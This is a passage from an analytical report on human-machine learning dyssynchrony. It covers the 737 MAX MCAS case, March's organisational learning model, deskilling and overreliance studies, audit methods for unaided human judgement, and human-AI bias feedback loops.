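In Bryant's most serious example of dyssynchrony, a pilot learns from experience while the flight control system learns quickly on its own, and the two fall out of sync. Bryant writes that aircraft have crashed for this reason, citing Clarke's *Why the World Wants Controls over Artificial Intelligence* (2019), but doesn't name any. Clarke mentions physical harm from "autonomous acts by artefacts such as cars and aircraft" and distinguishes machines with pre-programmed responses from those that change their responses with experience, as the flight control system in Bryant's example does.

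Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes best fit the description, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and the other in Ethiopia in March 2019. The US House Transportation Committee investigated them and published its final report in September 2020. Both crashes involved MCAS, software that pushed the aircraft's nose down under certain conditions. Boeing had added it because the MAX differed structurally from earlier 737s, according to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020). WHYY's *Congressional inquiry faults Boeing and FAA failures for deadly 737 Max plane* reports that faulty data from a single sensor caused MCAS to force each aircraft into repeated dives, from which the pilots eventually could not recover.

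MCAS applied fixed rules to its sensor readings and did not learn. The dives recurred because it kept applying those rules to a false reading. *Do coders need a code of conduct?* (Kattel, 2019), an article prompted by the crashes, also describes the software in modern aviation as rules-based, unlike the probabilistic software in self-driving cars. The University of York's *Accidental autonomy* (2019) argues that MCAS was autonomous in effect because it acted without involving the pilots. A system that follows fixed rules can be autonomous in this sense, as a thermostat is.

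Many pilots did not know that MCAS existed. Boeing left it out of the crew manuals and tried to convince regulators not to require simulator training, as Fox Business' *US House report blasts failures of Boeing, FAA in 737 MAX certification* reports. Pilots who had flown earlier 737s therefore brought habits from an aircraft without MCAS, and they got no feedback that could teach them about it before it activated.

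Pilots' reaction speed did matter in the cockpit. CBS News reports that Boeing assumed a pilot could respond to a problem with MCAS in about four seconds, although one of its test pilots had needed more than ten in a simulator. Neither figure measures how fast a pilot learns from one flight to the next. The crashes are therefore evidence of the danger of changing a machine without telling its operators, but they don't support Bryant's claim about a fast-learning machine and a slow-learning human, because MCAS could not learn.

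## Simulated organisations in which people and machines learn from each other

The 737 MAX pilots lacked information that Boeing had. An organisation can also fail to learn what its people know, if they give up that knowledge before the organisation records it. This happens in the simulation March (1991) built in *Exploration and Exploitation in Organizational Learning*, which varies how fast the people and the organisation learn. The simulation contains no AI, but later researchers added machines to it.

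### An organisation and its code

Reality in the model is a string of 30 values, each 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each of 50 people has a belief about every position, which can be 1, −1 or 0 for no opinion. The three are equally likely at the start, so the average person is right about ten positions, wrong about ten and undecided about ten. The organisation also has a set of beliefs, which March calls its code. The code represents the rules, norms and procedures that everyone shares, and starts at 0 in every position.

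Two kinds of learning take place in each period:

- People learn from the code. Where the code holds 1 or −1 and a person believes something else, that person switches to the code's value with probability p₁.
- The code learns from the people who are right about more positions than it is. If most of this superior group disagree with the code about a position, the code switches to their view with probability 1 − (1 − p₂)ᵏ. Here k is the number in the group who disagree with the code minus the number who agree with it.

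Nobody in the model checks a belief against reality, and people don't learn directly from one another. All of the organisation's knowledge comes from sorting the beliefs that people brought with them.

On average, each period removes a share p₁ of a person's disagreements with the code, so p₁ is a step size. If the code stays the same, half of the disagreements are gone after 6.6 periods at p₁ = 0.1 and after 0.3 periods at p₁ = 0.9. How fast the code learns depends on p₂ and on how much the best-informed people agree. With p₂ = 0.1, the code adopts their majority view 10% of the time when the majority is larger by one person and 65% of the time when it is larger by ten.

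### Three people and five beliefs

A small invented organisation shows what copying does. The true value is + in every position, so every minus is an error.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Number right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | + | + | + | − | − | 3 |
| Ana | + | + | + | + | − | 4 |
| Ben | + | − | + | − | + | 3 |
| Carla | − | + | − | − | − | 1 |

Only Ana is right more often than the code, so the code can learn position 4 from her. Ben knows the answer to position 5, but the code can't learn it from him because he has no more correct answers overall than the code does.

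Suppose everyone copies the whole code at once (p₁ = 1). After one period, all three people believe + + + − −. During that period, the code has one chance to pick up position 4 from Ana. If it does, everyone copies the correction in the next period and the organisation ends with four right answers. Otherwise it ends with three. In both cases, Ben's answer to position 5 is permanently lost.

With slower copying, the organisation can get all five right. In one possible sequence, the code learns position 4 from Ana while Ben copies only position 2, which gives him four right answers. In the next period, Ben copies position 4 and has all five. He is now ahead of the code, so it learns position 5 from him. This outcome required Ben to copy the code at positions 2 and 4 but keep his own answer at position 5. If nobody had copied the code, it would have learned position 4 from Ana and then stopped,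 because Ben would never have overtaken it.

Ana's correction depends on a race. In each period the code learns her answer with probability p₂, and she drops it with probability p₁. Leaving Ben and Carla aside, the chance that the code learns the answer in time is

p₂ / (1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂))

With p₂ = 0.5, this is 91% if p₁ is 0.1 and 53% if p₁ is 0.9.

The same arithmetic applies to the full model. About 17 of the 50 people start out right about any given position. If the code settles on the wrong value for that position and p₁ is 0.1, nearly six of them still hold the right value after ten periods. If p₁ is 0.9, fewer than two do after one period, and there is an 85% chance that nobody does after two. The code makes many such errors early on because it starts blank. Almost everyone is right more often than a blank code, so it takes its first beliefs from people who on average know nothing,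 and about half of those beliefs are wrong.

### When a difference in speed helps

March ran the simulation 80 times for each combination of learning rates. Everyone always ended up agreeing with the code. Faster learning brought agreement sooner, but often with less knowledge. By far the best results came when the code learned quickly and people learned slowly, which suggests that a mismatch in learning speed is not a fault in itself.

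A faster code ended up with more knowledge when people learned slowly, but a slower code did when they learned quickly. The rules suggest this is because people learn nothing from a position that is still blank in the code, so their different beliefs about it survive. If a slower code fills that position later, it can draw on a better-informed group.

An early evaluation could easily miss the harm from quick copying. The code is usually closer to reality than the average person, so someone who copies it benefits immediately. The harm appears later, when the code stops improving because nobody is left who disagrees with it.

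March also found that simulated organisations with a mix of fast learners (p₁ = 0.9) and slow learners (p₁ = 0.1) ended up with more knowledge than those in which everyone learned at the same average rate. Before beliefs settled, the slow learners contributed most of the gain from this mix, but the fast learners got most of the benefit, so individuals would have no obvious reason to choose to learn slowly. If the same holds in a hospital or a bank, the staff who take longest to adopt a system's recommendations may be supplying many of its corrections while appearing to need more training.

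*Exact solutions of the simplified March model for organizational learning* (2024) uses equations instead of simulation for a simpler version of the March model, and the equations' results agree well with simulated runs.

### New staff and a changing world

Newcomers can restore some of the variety. March found that when people copied the code quickly, moderate staff turnover improved it, even though recruits knew less on average than the people they replaced. Most of what long-serving staff know is already in the code, while a recruit occasionally knows something that isn't. When people copied slowly, turnover only made the code worse. Recruits chosen because they already agree with the code would also add much less.

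Turnover matters more when reality changes. In another set of runs, each value of reality had a 2% chance of flipping per period. At that rate, a fixed set of beliefs loses half its advantage over guessing in about 17 periods. Without turnover, the code's knowledge rose for a while and then fell to the level of guessing, because the code can't learn about changes from people who all agree with it. When each person had a 10% chance of being replaced per period, the code kept a moderate level of knowledge. *Exploration and Exploitation Revisited*, which adds features of real organisations to the model, also finds that a little turnover offsets quick copying. Letting people experiment freely helps a great deal too, as long as they don't overdo it.

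### Adding machines that learn

In *Coordinating Human and Machine Learning for Effective Organizational Learning* (2021), Timo Sturm and seven colleagues added machine learners to this organisation. Zhang's *Multi-agent modeling and analysis of the knowledge learning* (2023) describes how the machines work before extending the model to include trust. The machines learn both from people and independently, and they keep adding what they learn to the code, so the code no longer depends entirely on what people believe. People can also "reconfigure" a machine by adjusting it using what they know about the problem.

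The simulations varied how quickly people adopted the code's beliefs, how well the machines could learn when first set up, how intensively people reconfigured them, and how much reality changed. This literature treats slow adoption of the code's beliefs as exploration, because it preserves unusual ideas, and fast adoption as exploitation. A machine's initial learning capability is a measure of quality more than speed, so the evidence about learning speed comes mainly from the human side. Sturm (2023), in *Exploring Human and Artificial Intelligence Collaboration and Its Impact on Organizational Performance*, summarises the results as propositions about the direction of each effect, without giving sizes.

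The 2021 study found that machines with high initial capability reduce the need for human exploration. In the small organisation above, fast copying destroyed Ben's answer to position 5. A machine that works out position 5 from data can put that answer into the code even though nobody believes it any more, so fast copying does less harm. As long as the machine supplies the answer, people's loss of it doesn't count as suppression of human input, though it could if the machine fails or reality changes.

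Human adjustment of the machines was usually beneficial, but the effect of adding more of it depended on both the machine and the people.

| Machine's initial capability | People adopt the code quickly | People adopt the code slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Low | More adjustment helps, but by less and less | More adjustment helps, by more and more |
| High | The effect of adjustment weakens as it increases | Adjustment helps up to a point, then does harm |

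The columns may differ because people who copy the code quickly soon have nothing to teach a machine that isn't already in the code. People who copy it slowly have more to offer, which helps a weak machine. But some of their unusual beliefs are wrong, and if they keep adjusting a machine that was mostly right, they will eventually replace good answers with bad ones. Sturm concludes that organisations need at least moderate adjustment, should never remove people from it completely, and can't leave it to the IT department alone because it requires experts in the subject.

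The last finding is that relying on machines helped organisations in turbulent environments. The more reality changed, the more an organisation gained from machines that quickly turned knowledgeable people's beliefs into shared ones. Sturm suggests that this could reduce the need for harsher remedies such as forced staff turnover. The gain required machines with a high initial capability, which in practice means a large investment in setting them up. It also required people to keep exploring, which limits the earlier finding that capable machines reduce the need for exploration. An organisation that lets its staff converge on a good machine while conditions are stable may have too few people with different ideas when conditions change and their input to the machine matters most.

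In Sturm's account, Balasubramanian and colleagues (2022) argue that machine learning amplifies an organisation's tendency to stick with what it knows, while the 2021 simulations suggest that machine learning can reduce that tendency. Both can be right if the outcome depends on whether the machine brings in anything that people don't already believe.

### A trading desk at Allianz

There is some field evidence of people and a machine teaching each other. *The Case of Human-Machine Trading as Bilateral Organizational Learning* (Sturm, Koppe and colleagues, 2021) describes traders at the investment firm Allianz Global Investors. A machine-learning system recommended which trading algorithm to use. Traders could follow the advice or not, and their choices could be added to the system's training data.

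Trades made while the advice was available did slightly better than earlier ones (p = 0.007, with 3,797 trades in all). The ranks reported in Sturm's thesis imply that a randomly chosen trade from the advice period beat a randomly chosen earlier one about 52.5% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Changes in the market between the two periods could also have contributed. Traders with the advice did not perform significantly differently from the system trading alone (p = 0.34).

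The records show that the traders and the system influenced each other. Traders followed the advice less often in difficult markets, where the system had less experience, and used a wider range of algorithms than it recommended. When the researchers retrained the system on these trades, it changed its main recommendation for some simple trades from one algorithm to another and added two more. The study did not vary how fast either side learned.

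Sturm sees a dilemma in this. People and machines gain from each other because they approach the same problem differently, but every exchange makes them more alike. The machine could eventually have nothing new to learn from the traders, just as the code has nothing new to learn once everyone agrees with it.

### Changing reality as well as learning about it

In all the simulations so far, beliefs have no effect on reality. Real organisations also change their surroundings to fit what they believe, which organisation researchers call enactment. *Organizational Learning and Enactment in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues, 2024) adds enactment to a simulation in which people and AI both learn. The best way to coordinate learning with action depended largely on how people learned, and on allowing both people and AI to act for the organisation. In models of this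 kind, how people learn usually means how quickly they adopt shared beliefs.

Hendriks's 2025 dissertation, *The Impact of Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration on Learning*, gives the example of an AI that selects job candidates using practices it learned by itself. Its choices gradually change the organisation's idea of a good candidate, a self-fulfilling prophecy like the one in the transplant example. According to the dissertation, organisations may not need to coordinate every action closely if people and AI periodically realign their beliefs. Bryant's diagrams also relied on regular points at which a fast learner and a slow one meet, so the simulation lends that part of the theory some support.

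*The Impact of Human-Artificial Intelligence Partnerships on Organizational Learning* (Hendriks, Sturm and colleagues, 2023) simulates organisations in which each person works with an artificial assistant. Performance was highest when person and assistant influenced each other equally. This seems to conflict with March's result, in which the organisation did best when the code learned fast and people learned slowly. The models' different structures may explain the conflict. March's shared code can combine what 50 people know, so the organisation benefits if they stay different while the code learns from them all, whereas an assistant with one partner has only that person to learn from. Designers therefore can't assume that either equal or unequal learning rates are better in general, and should first ask whether the machine learns from one person or from many.

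### What the result depends on

In these models, learning rates alone can suppress human input, even though the simulated people are neither lazy nor distrustful. They adopt beliefs that are usually better than their own, but in doing so they give up the few of their own that the organisation still needed. Experiments with real people are needed to establish how often this happens.

The result depends heavily on how the models represent knowledge. A simulated person has one belief per position, so adopting the code's value erases the old one. A real doctor can follow a protocol for years while remembering why it seems wrong for certain patients, and the organisation can still recover that knowledge by asking. Real people also get new information from their own cases, while the simulated people in March's model never observe reality. Some real people are harder to convince than the models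 assume. In a laboratory experiment in Hendriks's dissertation, teams often disregarded better solutions from AI in favour of their own expertise.

March's model also simplifies reality by making every position in it independent, so a correct belief is useful whatever else a person believes. In medicine, knowing the right dose may be worth little without the right diagnosis, and copying half of a good treatment plan could be worse than copying none of it. *When Should AI Follow?* (2025) makes the structure of the task central to its model of how people and AI adapt together.

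The code also learns only from people who are right more often than it is, so the organisation needs a way to identify them. A trading firm can do this by comparing profits. A hospital that rarely learns whether an alert was correct may instead favour the views of senior or confident staff, and the advantage of a fast-learning code could disappear.

A machine added to an organisation may share its staff's blind spots. Suppose the staff all agree and are right about 24 of 30 positions, and the machine is also right about 24. If the machine learned from the staff's past decisions, it may be wrong about the same six and so unable to correct them. If its errors are unrelated to theirs, it will on average be right about 4.8 of the six positions they have wrong, and wrong about 4.8 of the 24 they have right. The organisation then gains only if it can tell who is right when they disagree, and it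 can't judge this from overall accuracy, which is the same for both.

CHARTwatch learned partly from doctors' decisions to transfer patients, so it could make some of the same mistakes. An auditor can check for this by having experienced staff judge a set of cases before they see the machine's advice, waiting for reliable outcomes, and then calculating the machine's accuracy on only the cases the staff got wrong. In the example, this figure would be 80% for the machine with unrelated errors and zero for the one that copied the staff. Real figures will usually be lower than the machine's overall accuracy, since some cases are hard for everyone. If the figure is close to zero, the machine can't replace the variety of judgement lost when staff converge, so the organisation should record staff disagreements before that happens.

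## Evidence that people contribute less as the machine improves

In the simulated organisations, people gave up useful knowledge by copying a source that was usually right. Real people may also justifiably lose influence because the machine has become more accurate. If doctors override a risk model half as often as they did last year, the hospital may be losing useful knowledge from its doctors, or the model may have improved. To call the decline suppression, an auditor has to show that decisions no longer use human information that would still improve them.

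### How much influence people should lose

Suppose a doctor and a model each estimate how many days a patient will stay in hospital. If both are right on average and their errors are unrelated, the most accurate combination weights each estimate by the inverse of its error variance, which is its average squared error. This gives

best human weight = m / (m + h)

where m is the machine's error variance and h is the doctor's. Both start at 1. The machine's variance then falls by 10% a week and the doctor's by 1%, which means half-lives of 6.6 and 69 weeks.

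| Week | Machine's error variance | Doctor's error variance | Best human weight | Rise in error variance from ignoring the doctor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% | 100% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.90 | 28% | 39% |
| 20 | 0.12 | 0.82 | 13% | 15% |
| 40 | 0.01 | 0.67 | 2% | 2% |

The doctor keeps improving but still loses most of the influence because the machine learns faster. A mismatch in learning speed can therefore justify a large decline in human influence without any suppression. At week 20, a hospital would be right to give the doctor's estimate a weight of 13%, and ignoring it would waste information. By week 40, the estimate may not be worth the doctor's time.

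These figures depend heavily on the assumption that the errors are independent. If they have a correlation of r, the formula becomes

best human weight = (m − r√(mh)) / (m + h − 2r√(mh))

At week 20, a correlation of 0.2 between the doctor's and the machine's errors lowers the best weight on the doctor's estimate from 13% to 7%, and ignoring the doctor then raises the error variance by less than 4%. At a correlation of 0.39, the doctor's estimate adds nothing. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) reports that correlations between human forecasters typically range from 0.1 to 0.3, and that the measured average between pairs of AI models from three different companies was 0.77. A second model may therefore be a poor substitute for a person who is less accurate but makes different mistakes.

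Human judgements can improve joint decisions even where machines outperform people. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* (2024) examines a task in which language models predict the results of neuroscience studies better than people do. According to the Max Planck Institute for Neurobiology of Behavior, human judgements still help, provided that both sides are more confident when they are more likely to be right and that they tend to make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a similar result from simulated groups of doctors and AI models working on more than 2,100 written cases. These studies compared ways of combining judgements and did not vary learning speed.

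In other cases people have too much influence. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a randomised trial in which doctors scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. Those doctors would have done better if they had deferred to it more. The paper also covers a Swedish trial of breast screening in which AI support cut the reading workload by 44%, while cancers detected rose from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 women. The trial didn't test whether more human reading on top of the AI would have found even more. Both trials compared people with and without AI and didn't vary how fast it learned.

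### When people copy the advice

An AI adviser can reduce what people contribute even if it doesn't learn. Fügener and colleagues (2021) used a mathematical model, experiments and a simulation to study how AI advice affects "unique human knowledge", meaning what people know and the AI doesn't. The advice made people's answers more accurate but also more alike, and their unique knowledge shrank. In simulations based on the experimental data, groups of people with AI advice were far less effective as crowds than groups without it. Personalising the advice reduced the problem. The study compared advice with no advice and did not vary learning speed.

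*One AI Signal, Many Human Judgments* (2026) models how a group can become less accurate even as its members' individual judgements become more accurate. People judge a piece of online information one after another, and each can see the earlier judgements and the same AI indicator. In one set of simulations, 60 people each have a private impression that is right 70% of the time. Once they believe that the AI is more accurate than their own impressions, they follow it and stop recording those impressions. If the AI is right 85% of the time, the group is also right 85% of the time. If all 60 people had recorded independent impressions, the majority would have been right more than 99% of the time.

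Each person in this model does better by following the AI, so an auditor who checked individual accuracy would see only an improvement. The loss also begins abruptly, when the AI's perceived accuracy passes 70% and human input stops, whereas in the hospital example the best human weight falls a little every week. Giving each user an independent AI prediction solved the problem in the simulations, but that may be hard in practice if different companies' models make errors as similar as those Spiro measured. The simulations varied the AI's accuracy and how much weight people gave it, but not how fast either side learned.

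*Who Benefits from AI?* (Riedl and Bogert, 2024) provides field evidence that people's choices become less diverse when they get feedback from the same AI. The study followed 52,000 people on an online chess platform for more than five years, and 42 natural experiments on the platform indicate that the AI caused the loss of diversity. Players who sought AI feedback seemed to learn from it, but the gains disappeared in analyses that accounted for their motivation. The study compared more and less exposure to AI feedback, not machines that improve at different rates.

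Less variety is suppression only if something of value disappears, which isn't the case when a chess player drops a bad opening. The loss is more worrying in work that depends on having many different ideas. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) reports a reanalysis by Meincke and colleagues of ideas for new toys, in which only 6% of the ideas generated with ChatGPT were unique, compared with 100% of the human ones. The review also cites a contrary result from Ueshima and colleagues, who found that simple autonomous agents prompted new associations in human groups and led to more innovative ideas. An AI can add variety if it contributes something the group wasn't already considering.

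Spiro found no detectable copying of AI answers among forecasters on Metaculus, a website where people estimate the chances of future events. For 179 questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the study compared the crowd's last forecast before that month with its first forecast after January 2023. The forecasts moved toward AI models' answers, but they also moved toward what eventually happened. After adjusting for this, Spiro estimated that the crowd had closed 2.3% of its distance from the models' answers, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.7% to 7.3%. The forecasts did not become less varied either.

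This is weak evidence against copying in general. The study had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect as small as the one it estimated, and it didn't record who had used AI. It also used newer models in place of the ChatGPT of early 2023, whose answers may have been different. These forecasters had little reason to copy, since the crowd's average squared error was 0.084 and the best model's was 0.161. The study compared periods before and after AI became widely available, so it didn't measure learning speed.

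### When a better machine makes checking seem unnecessary

People can also stop gathering information that the machine doesn't have. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua models a recruiter who receives an AI's signal about a job candidate. The recruiter can act on the signal or put effort into examining the application, which in the model always reveals the right answer. The effort is worthwhile only if the signal leaves enough doubt, which happens less often when the AI is more precise.

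Dell'Acqua proves that joint accuracy can fall and then rise again as the AI improves. The table applies the model's formulas to an invented case in which half of the candidates are good and the effort of examining an application offsets a fifth of the value of a right decision.

| AI's accuracy alone | Applications the recruiter examines | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 65% | 90% | 98.6% |
| 75% | 60% | 96.0% |
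| 82% | 39% | 95.7% |
| 94% | 12% | 97.8% |

As the AI's accuracy rises from 65% to 82%, joint errors triple. The recruiter is still better off, because the time saved outweighs the extra mistakes. This is suppression as defined here, because the recruiter no longer produces information that would improve the decision. An employer might still accept it, depending on what a bad hire costs and who pays. A design that aims only to maximize joint accuracy would keep people examining applications even when the benefit is tiny.

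Dell'Acqua then hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 applications each for a software engineering job. He randomly assigned each recruiter a perfect AI, a good one, a less good one or none, and the recruiters knew which kind they had. The applications came from a survey that had measured people's mathematical ability, so there was a right answer for every candidate. Recruiters with the better AI were less accurate than those with the worse AI. They also spent less time on each application and were more likely to select the AI's choice automatically. These effects came mainly from experienced recruiters.

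This experiment comes closer than most to testing whether people contribute less as machines improve, because it varied the quality of the machine. But each recruiter worked with one kind of AI throughout, so it did not vary learning speed. People whose AI improves gradually might keep examining applications out of habit, at least for a while. The experiment also found that recruiters with the lower-quality AI got better at using it and improved their performance.

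### When skills fade

People may lose the ability to do part of a job if a machine does it for them for long enough. The best-known evidence in medicine comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems can mark suspicious areas on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centres that introduced such a system at the end of 2021. From then on, the date of a colonoscopy determined whether it used AI, so the same doctors still worked without it on some days.

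In the three months before AI was introduced, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the 648 colonoscopies done without AI, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower than before. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

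The study was observational, so something other than AI may have caused the drop. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, urges caution for this reason in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025). The patients may have changed, for example. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the total number of procedures in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Even with AI, doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of the later patients they examined, a lower rate than before they had AI, although this difference could be due to chance. The doctors may have lost skill that the AI only partly made up for, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

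Other details make the result less clear. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. Detection fell most at the centres that had started with the highest rates, which would also happen if those rates had been high partly by luck.

Two other studies found no decline. One, *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025), followed a single centre for three years, with AI installed in half of the examination rooms. It analysed 4,712 patients, matching those examined with AI to similar patients examined without it. Without AI, detection rates held steady for doctors who started with low rates and rose for those who started with high rates. The doctors who improved may have learned something from the AI, although three more years of practice could also explain the improvement. An editorial on the study, *Long-term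 learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that the research team included developers of the AI system.

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 Norwegian doctors perform colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The table shows the share in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

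| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes odds up to 24% lower, which rules out a drop as large as the 31% estimated in Poland, though the two studies counted different things. The result for the inexperienced doctors is harder to interpret. They were still learning the procedure, and more than a year passed on average between the first phase and the last, so practice could have hidden a loss of skill.

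Pedersen and colleagues point out that the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian ones had stopped. The harm may therefore be temporary. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who come to rely on AI may be less motivated and less focused without it. If so, the doctors still had the skill but were less attentive, and retraining them would be the wrong remedy. An auditor can test this by measuring unaided performance on scattered days without AI and again after several weeks without it, because a lapse of attention should disappear sooner than a loss of skill.

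All three studies varied whether doctors had AI, not how fast the AI learned. A system that never changed after installation could cause the same loss of skill, because the loss comes from lack of practice.

### When output arrives faster than people can check it

The programmers' complaint in the Orange article doesn't show how many flaws they missed in the code AI wrote for them. A simple calculation shows how more flaws could get through even as the machine becomes more accurate.

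Suppose an AI writes 40 code changes a week and 10% of them contain a serious flaw. A reviewer has time to check all 40 and catches 80% of the flaws, so of the four flaws a week, an average of 0.8 get through. The AI's output then grows by 10% a week while its flaw rate falls by 10% a week. After ten weeks it writes about 104 changes a week and 3.5% of them are flawed, so it still produces about 3.6 flaws a week. But the reviewer can still check only 40 changes, so about 2.5 flaws a week get through, about three times as many as at the start.

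The reviewer now finds about 1.1 flaws a week, down from 3.2. A manager who tracked only this number might conclude that review had become less useful and assign fewer hours to it. A better measure is the number of flaws in changes that nobody checked, which an auditor can estimate by carefully reviewing a random sample of those changes.

Short reviews don't prove that reviewers are overloaded. Dell'Acqua's recruiters all had the same number of applications, but those with better AI spent less time on them. An auditor can test whether overload is the cause by keeping the AI version fixed, planting known flaws in the work, and randomly giving some reviewers more changes to check than others. If reviewers with a light load catch many more of the planted flaws, those with a heavy load were overloaded. If both groups miss just as many, reviewers may have stopped looking carefully, or they may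 lack the skill to find the flaws.

The right remedy also depends on the cause. Overloaded reviewers need less work or quicker ways to check it. The AI's explanations may not help, since research cited by Moghaddam and Alipour found that explanations reduce over-reliance only when they make checking easy compared with doing the task.

### Testing what unaided judgements would add

All four routes to suppression can look the same in the records, with people agreeing with the machine more often. An auditor can find out how useful human judgement still is by collecting it before people see any advice. For a random sample of cases, the system records the person's estimate before showing the machine's. The person still gets the advice, about a minute later.

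Once the outcomes are known, the auditor fits a line through the origin to

outcome − machine's estimate = w × (human estimate − machine's estimate)

The slope w is the best weight to give the human's estimate. If the machine predicts a stay of 10 days, the doctor predicts 14 and the patient stays 11, the outcome lies a quarter of the way from the machine's estimate to the doctor's. A single case could be luck, but over many cases the slope shows how far the machine's estimates should move toward the doctor's. The calculation doesn't require independent errors, because the data already reflect any correlation between them. If either side's estimates are too high or too low on average, the auditor should correct for that first.

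With the error variances from week 20 of the hospital example, a sample of about 50 cases gives an 80% chance of detecting that the best human weight is above zero. If the errors have a correlation of 0.2, the same chance requires about 220 cases. Yes-or-no outcomes carry less information, so they usually require more cases. For these outcomes, the auditor can collect probabilities from the human and the machine, combine them in a logistic regression, and check on fresh cases whether the combination predicts better than the machine alone.

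The next step is to compare this combination with the decisions that people and the machine made together. If the combination is clearly better, the joint decisions are losing useful information. Repeating the test every few months helps to show where the loss occurs.

| Change since the first test | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The machine is more accurate, and people's unaided accuracy is the same or better | Justified decline in the best human weight |
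| Unaided judgements would still help, but final decisions follow the machine | People copy the advice |
| People's unaided errors look more like the machine's | People have absorbed the machine's views |
| People's unaided accuracy has fallen | Loss of skill or attention |
| Unaided judgements help only when people have extra time | Overload |

The first test should take place before the machine goes into use. If people have already lost skill, the test will correctly show that their judgement adds little, and the auditor might mistake the loss for a justified decline. People may also try harder when they know their estimates will be scored, so the result shows what they can contribute, which may be more than they usually do.

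An organisation can also make the sampling permanent and use the unaided judgements in its decisions. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, simulated a procedure in which a person and an AI judge each case separately. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person who has seen no AI advice decides. The simulation used more than 41,000 human decisions from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer and spotting fake videos. The procedure was more accurate in all ten datasets than giving one person the AI's advice, by 4.45 percentage points overall.

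The reason was that people had followed the AI too little. When the AI was right and contradicted their first answer, people took its advice only 34% of the time, while the second person in the new procedure sided with the AI 71% of the time. When the AI was wrong and the first person was right, people kept their answer 80% of the time, but the second person supported it only 47% of the time. The new procedure therefore discarded more correct human answers than ordinary advice did, but it was still more accurate overall because the AI was right in 77% of cases. An auditor who counted only overruled human answers would have missed this gain and concluded that the procedure suppressed human judgment.

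Part of the gain probably comes from the extra person, whom the procedure needed in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues compared ways of using AI and did not vary how fast the AI learned. The procedure did worse than AI that explained its advice in three of 16 conditions, all from a study of fake hotel reviews in which people working alone were right only 51% of the time.

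## Bias that grows between an AI system and its users

People who follow a more accurate machine usually benefit, but they can also pick up its errors, some of which may have come from people. Suppose a bank's loan officers are slightly too strict with applicants from one district. A model trained on their decisions may be stricter still, and officers who work with it may become stricter themselves. If the next model learns from the officers' new decisions, the error can grow again.

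*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024, *Nature Human Behaviour*) reports experiments with 1,401 people that tested most of this loop.

### Sad faces and happy faces

Fifty people each saw 100 arrays of 12 faces, with half a second for each array, and said whether the faces were on average more sad or more happy. Exactly half of the arrays were sadder, but people answered "more sad" slightly too often. The researchers trained an image classifier on these 5,000 answers and tested it on 300 new arrays. The classifier answered "more sad" far too often.

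Another 50 people then judged 150 arrays alone, followed by 300 with the AI. For each of the 300, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's and could change theirs. Glickman and Sharot measured bias in the first answer, so people could not have copied the AI's answer to that array.

| Who judged | Answered "more sad" |
|---|---|
| First group of people | 53.1% |
| AI trained on their answers | 65.3% |
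| New people, before working with the AI | 49.9% |
| The same people, first 50 arrays with the AI | 50.7% |
| The same people, last 50 arrays with the AI | 61.4% |

The new participants averaged 56.3% over all 300 arrays. If they were converging on the AI's 65.3%, they halved the gap about every 130 arrays.

The researchers trained the AI once, on the first group's answers, and never retrained it on the second group's. The experiment therefore shows one pass around the loop, from people to an AI to other people. It does not show that the bias keeps growing with further passes, and the researchers did not vary how fast the people or the AI learned.

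### Why the classifier exaggerated

A classifier that must give one answer per case is most accurate when it gives the most likely one. Suppose people call a certain kind of ambiguous array sad 60% of the time. A model that answered "sad" at random 60% of the time would match a person's answer in 52% of cases (0.6² + 0.4²). A model that always answered "sad" would match it in 60%, so training favours that model, and a 60% tendency in people becomes a 100% tendency in the model.

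An invented set of 100 arrays shows how this adds up:

| Kind of array | Number | People answer "sad" | Classifier answers "sad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly sad | 35 | 70% | 100% |
| Ambiguous | 30 | 60% | 100% |
| Clearly happy | 35 | 30% | 0% |
| All | 100 | 53% | 65% |

The classifier exaggerates in both directions on the clear arrays, so the effects cancel out, but it exaggerates only towards "sad" on the ambiguous ones. The totals match the experiment, but the real classifier labelled 66% of new arrays correctly, whereas this simplified one would label 85% correctly.

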